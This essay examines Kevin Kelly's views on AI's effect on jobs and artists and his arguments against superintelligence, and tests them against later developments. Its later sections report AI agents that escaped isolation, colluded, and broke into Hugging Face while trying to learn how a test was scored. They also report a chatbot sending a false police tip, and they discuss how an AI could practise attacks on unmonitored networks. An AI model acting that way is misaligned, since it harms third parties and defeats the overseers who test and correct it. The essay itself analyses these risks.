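Nobody seems to have claimed the $200 publicly. A bounty for names is a poor way to measure AI's effect on jobs, because when a company decides not to hire a graduate or a client stops commissioning an illustrator, nobody gets fired and often nobody knows the reason. The payroll and freelance studies can detect these losses because they count jobs and commissions, even when nobody can name the person who would have had them.

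Kelly was slightly more careful in his interview with Peter and Riemer, after a talk in March 2023. He said that "very, very few" people would lose their jobs, then simplified this to no one, and added that people would lose their job descriptions instead. He does not appear to have withdrawn the line about artists, but *A Proposal for Universal National Service*, his 2026 essay in The Technium, describes some outdoor, health care and data-collecting work as "among the last jobs to be replaced by AI". He now takes it for granted that AI will replace jobs, and considers which will last longest.

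In another essay on the same site, Kelly hopes that AI agents will take over the tasks anyone can do and leave people with those only they can do, so that each person slowly invents a job. This describes his own career well. But most people earn their living from tasks that many others could do, and they would need an income while they invented their new jobs.

### Artists whose work trains the models

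In 2023 Ferriss also brought up artists on websites such as ArtStation and DeviantArt, whose work AI companies had used to train image generators. Anyone could now ask for a picture in a particular artist's style. Ferriss sympathized with the artists and thought they might be losing commissions. He recalled Kelly's view that people will copy a relevant artist anyway, and that for anyone else it hardly matters whether their work is in the training data. Kelly agreed. He expected companies to sell models trained only on work that was out of copyright or whose makers had consented, which Ferriss called "fair trade AI artwork". Kelly also expected artists to train models on their own pictures. Once a model needed far fewer examples, he thought, people would be eager to have their work included.

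In March 2023, Adobe had already announced an image generator that it said it had trained on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. But such models do not help an artist whose style people can imitate with other models.

At the time, Kelly told Peter and Riemer that copyright, which controls copies, does not suit machines that learn. He proposed a "right of reference" that would give people whose work had trained an AI some credit for, or a stake in, what the AI made. He admitted that nobody knew how to trace their influence on a particular image and that researchers might never find a way.

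He has since moved away from the idea of paying them. In notes on The Technium, he favours treating training as fair use. He argues that nobody can calculate the influence of a single source, and that removing an average one would make virtually no difference to a model's output. In *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, also on The Technium, he predicts that authors will soon pay AI companies to include their books, because readers will never hear of a book that the AIs were not trained on. He wrote this after Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, or about $3,000 a book, half of which goes to the publisher. The judge had accepted training itself as fair use where a company obtained the books fairly. Kelly found four of his own books among the pirated ones and felt honoured.

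These two arguments conflict. If removing a book makes almost no difference, its author has little reason to pay for including it. Kelly could answer that a book on an obscure subject matters a great deal when somebody asks about it. But then its contribution is not negligible, and the author has a better claim to payment.

Kelly's prediction also suits some creators better than others. A writer who wants his ideas to reach as many people as possible gains when an AI repeats them, but an illustrator who lives on commissions may lose one each time an AI supplies a picture in her style, even if her influence grows.

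## Kelly's doubts about superintelligence and the dangers he did accept

Kelly said little to Ferriss about superintelligence, although he had been arguing against the usual forecasts of it since 2008. In 2015 he spent only a few seconds on a listener's question about the singularity, and Ferriss's published notes omit his answer. When another listener asked which threat nobody was expecting, Kelly named underpopulation, according to a comment under the notes.

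In 2016 Ferriss raised the subject himself, asking what Kelly would say to people who feared the "rise of the machines" and mentioning Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Kelly called this "possible but very unlikely". When Ferriss asked why, Kelly said he had a lot of reasons but gave only one, that automation would create more jobs than it destroyed. This addresses a different worry, since AI could create millions of jobs and still escape human control. Ferriss didn't point this out and next asked about virtual reality.

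Later Ferriss asked what people were wrong to worry about. Kelly told listeners to stop worrying about AI "taking over and killing us all" and about genetically modified crops. He defended the crops, saying that gene editing gives people more control than breeding does, but he offered no argument about AI. He had also moved from calling a takeover unlikely to calling it no worry at all. An unlikely disaster can still be worth worrying about, just as it is sensible to insure a house against a fire that will probably never happen.

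### The dangers Kelly accepted

Kelly did worry about cyberattacks between countries. The night before the conversation, he had watched *Zero Days*, a documentary about Stuxnet, the computer virus the United States and Israel used to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges. It convinced him that software can destroy physical equipment. He wanted to know whether such an attack was an act of war, and whether it was acceptable for one country to disrupt another's banks. He said there were no rules, and that nobody could even discuss them while governments kept their programs secret. This was slightly overstated, because in 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, had agreed at the United Nations that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, though the agreement was voluntary.

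Kelly thought AI made the problem worse because the Pentagon had just received money to turn AI into a weapon. American drones had already killed a US citizen in Yemen without a trial, though people still steered the aircraft and commanders decided whether to strike. Waiting for a human decision slows a drone down, so Kelly expected pressure to let drones decide whom to kill, which he called "very scary". Such a drone would not need general intelligence, so by his own account a narrow AI can be dangerous.

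Ferriss then said that DeepMind and similar groups had ethics committees, and that some people thought the real danger lay with fast-moving loners, in China or elsewhere, who did not put safety first. He asked what sort of person would cause a big mess. Kelly thought it was too early to guess, but stressed that people were developing AI all over the world. Going by history, he expected "an AI disaster of some sort". Ferriss agreed that one was inevitable, just as a country with large water projects will eventually have a terrible flood. Kelly wanted people to be ready for the disaster and not "freak out", because he expected many to demand an end to AI research.

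### The five assumptions

Kelly's April 2017 essay on The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, contains the argument missing from the interview. He wrote that people who expect a superhuman AI to take over soon are making five assumptions without evidence.

People who expect superintelligence assume first that AI is already growing smarter than us at an exponential rate. Kelly replied that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He also asked AI experts for a measure on which AI was doubling at regular intervals, and they had none. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting the singularity, told him that AI advances one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially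 more effort.

The second assumption is that people will build a general-purpose intelligence like their own. Kelly argued that human intelligence is not general, because it evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He added that engineers cannot optimize everything at once, so a mind that did everything would be like a Swiss army knife, worse at each task than a mind specialized for it.

Kelly disputed the assumption that silicon can hold a human mind. He argued that computers are equivalent to one another only if they have unlimited memory and time. In his view, a machine that had to think like a person at a person's speed would need something very like brain tissue, and it would then be cheaper to make a human, which takes nine months.

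Kelly also rejected the idea that intelligence can grow without limit. As far as science knows, no other physical quantity is infinite, and he asked why humans couldn't already be near the maximum. He expected a "Cambrian explosion" of new kinds of mind, like the rapid spread of animal forms about 540 million years ago, instead of one mind that kept growing.

The last assumption is that a superintelligence could quickly solve most of our problems. Kelly calls this "thinkism", the belief that thinking can solve problems without trial and use in the world.

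Kelly admitted that he could be wrong. He agreed with OpenAI that people should work out how to give AI values that match ours, but he put superhuman AI in the same class as an asteroid strike, which he later used as an example of a danger too remote to guide policy. The comparison assumes that superhuman AI is remote, which is what he needs to prove. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, so the chance in any decade is about 1 in 50,000. Astronomers can estimate this from craters and orbits, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Superintelligence also differs from an asteroid strike in that companies are trying to bring it about.

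### Replies to the essay

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He pointed out that all five of Kelly's answers could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because it only has to outperform us and need not resemble us or be unlimited. Felten gave the example of a baseball center fielder, who must run, throw and hit. Every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at all three, and so is a better player however one weighs them. A machine could surpass people in the same way without anyone measuring intelligence on a single scale.

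A machine could take over without meeting Felten's condition. It could overpower people by being better than them at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, even if it were worse at many other things.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, another reply to Kelly, argues that the trade-offs in human thinking come from our biology and need not limit AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs billions of cycles in the same time. A brain must also fit inside a skull, but a data centre can be as large as its owner can afford.

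Engineers face the trade-offs Kelly describes only while their budget is fixed. With a bigger budget, they can improve everything at once. A modern phone takes better pictures than an early digital camera and calculates faster than a desktop computer of the 1990s, though it specializes in neither.

### Thinkism and its two uses

Kelly had introduced his fifth argument in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), where he imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday in February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. Believers in the singularity had described an AI that worked out how to design proteins in a few hours, ordered them from laboratories by email, and within days had microscopic machines that could build better ones. Kelly replied that experiments on living things take months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and that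 even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations do not solve the problem, because they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and somebody must then check them against the real thing.

In 2008 Kelly thought it "very possible" that an intelligence beyond ours would emerge by 2045 or long before. His thinkism argument therefore does not depend on his later claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and it is the stronger of the two arguments.

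Later work on proteins has supported part of it. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods. It was very fast, but it had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about fifty years.

In 2023, Kelly also used the idea of thinkism to support his argument that people who ban a technology lose the chance to steer it. He told Ferriss that thinking about chatbots could not have replaced using them, because even their inventors had no idea how people would use them.

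Learning by use works only if people survive their mistakes and can correct them. Bostrom had argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error does not work for dangers that could end humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Kelly could answer that an AI also needs trial and error, so its early attempts to seize power would probably fail and people would notice. But some steps would not need slow experiments. An AI can test an attack on a computer network in seconds, and may be able to practise on an unmonitored copy of the network.

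### Whether AI learned to reason

Kelly's doubts in 2023 were more specific. He told Ferriss that current AI could recognize and generate patterns but could not do symbolic logic or inductive reasoning. He had made a similar point in *Episode 75* of Voices in AI, where he described all deep learning as varieties of perception. He granted that larger models kept surprising people, but he was fairly sure that size alone would not be enough. He suspected that AI would need some control from above, just as Wikipedia had grown from the bottom up and still needed editors. He said a leap to other kinds of reasoning "would be huge", but he saw no evidence of one. He thought AI might instead spread very fast without improving very fast.

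The leap came soon afterwards. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. In September 2026 QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, compared with about 5 per cent for the best model in July 2025. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refutes two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

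Kelly had also told Ferriss that a chatbot averages everything people have written, so its answers are mostly correct but bland. Averaging cannot explain the proof that OpenAI released in November 2026, which settles how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), it is 9/4, so the model was right to contradict the prevailing guess.

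Such results fit Kelly's idea of AIs as "artificial aliens" better. In 2023 he compared them to Spock and Yoda, and expected them to be used mainly to come up with ideas that no human would have had.

Mathematics is also the subject in which thinkism comes closest to being true, because a computer can check a formal proof without a physical experiment. Kelly's argument still holds in the laboratory. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

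### One general model or many specialists

In 2023 Kelly predicted that engineers would build AIs mainly for particular tasks, and that a general AI would also exist but be best at none of them. He expected people to be furious that a machine could be so brilliant at one thing and so stupid at another, a combination he called "dumbsmarten".

Google DeepMind has since tested both approaches on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024 it used two programs built for mathematics, which together scored 28 points out of 42. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs needed up to three days for some of them. A year later a version of Gemini, the company's general model, scored 35 points working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Specialized programs remain useful, but a general model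 can run one when it would help.

Different abilities also tend to rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, compared dozens of language models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A single factor accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the differences in their scores. This undermines Kelly's expectation that progress in one ability would reduce progress in others. It does not show that intelligence is one thing in all possible minds, because most of these models had learned from similar text by similar methods.

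His "dumbsmarten" machines still exist, though. In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results a computer can check and how well it does on open-ended ones. A takeover would involve much open-ended work, so this gap is somewhat reassuring while it lasts.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

Kelly asked in 2017 for a measure on which AI doubled at regular intervals. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, supplied one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measured the length of mostly software tasks by how long they took skilled people, then found the length each model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is the kind of evidence Kelly said he could not find, although completing longer tasks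 is not the same as being more intelligent.

Steady doubling differs from an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve faster and faster by improving itself. Kelly argued that creating more intelligence takes data, experiments and failures as well as thinking about it. Yet his own list of possible minds included one that creates a greater mind, which then creates a still greater one. And AI experiments mostly run on computers, so they go faster than experiments on cells, although the largest take months and are very expensive.

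Google DeepMind's account of its own work supported Kelly at first. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. The company's index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview reported by The News International in November 2026, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

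OpenAI's figures point more clearly to an acceleration. That month the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual formulas would suggest a slowdown. The calculation doesn't separate the effect of AI doing research from the effects of people or computing power. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. Even so, Kelly's claim of "zero evidence" for exponential growth is out of date, and his doubt about self-improvement is weaker than it was even in early 2026.

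### Many AIs and loss of control

In 2023, Kelly also answered the idea of a "monolithic AI taking over" by insisting on speaking of AIs in the plural. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take a similar view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the idea of a single giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, and they expect an intelligence explosion to be plural and social. They may well be right, but having many AIs does not make AI safe, because the AIs can act together.

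OpenAI found this out in July 2026, when agents it was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. They were not trying to take over anything, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

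In 2016 Kelly expected that "someone will abuse" AI. The break-in was different because the agents themselves chose a harmful way to pursue an ordinary goal. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and its investigators could learn from it, which fits Kelly's argument about use. But people do not always notice such incidents quickly. In the same month as the break-in, Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and Fortune reported in October that the company took two months to detect and report it.

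In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

### Kelly's position in 2026

Kelly still rejects both the hopes and the fears. The historian Nils Gilman, who interviewed him about singularities that September, introduces him in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026) as someone who refuses to believe in "either heaven or hell". A researcher named Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, supported him and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10 per cent. Gilman notes a critic's objection that Hubinger had no basis for this figure. But the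 estimate is more than 5,000 times the risk from a large asteroid, so Kelly's comparison fails if Hubinger is even roughly right.

Kelly's claim about specialization would regain credibility if companies found that, even with more computing power, they had to give up ability in one field to gain it in another. To test self-improvement, a company could hold its computing power and staff steady and see whether progress still sped up as AI did more of the research. Kelly's argument against thinkism would be much weaker if AI greatly shortened the time from a new idea to a tested drug, which now usually takes more than ten years.

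His belief that people can learn to steer AI by using it is much harder to test. Each failure that a company catches and repairs, especially one caught early, is evidence for this belief. But small, repairable failures cannot establish that the first very large one will also be repairable.
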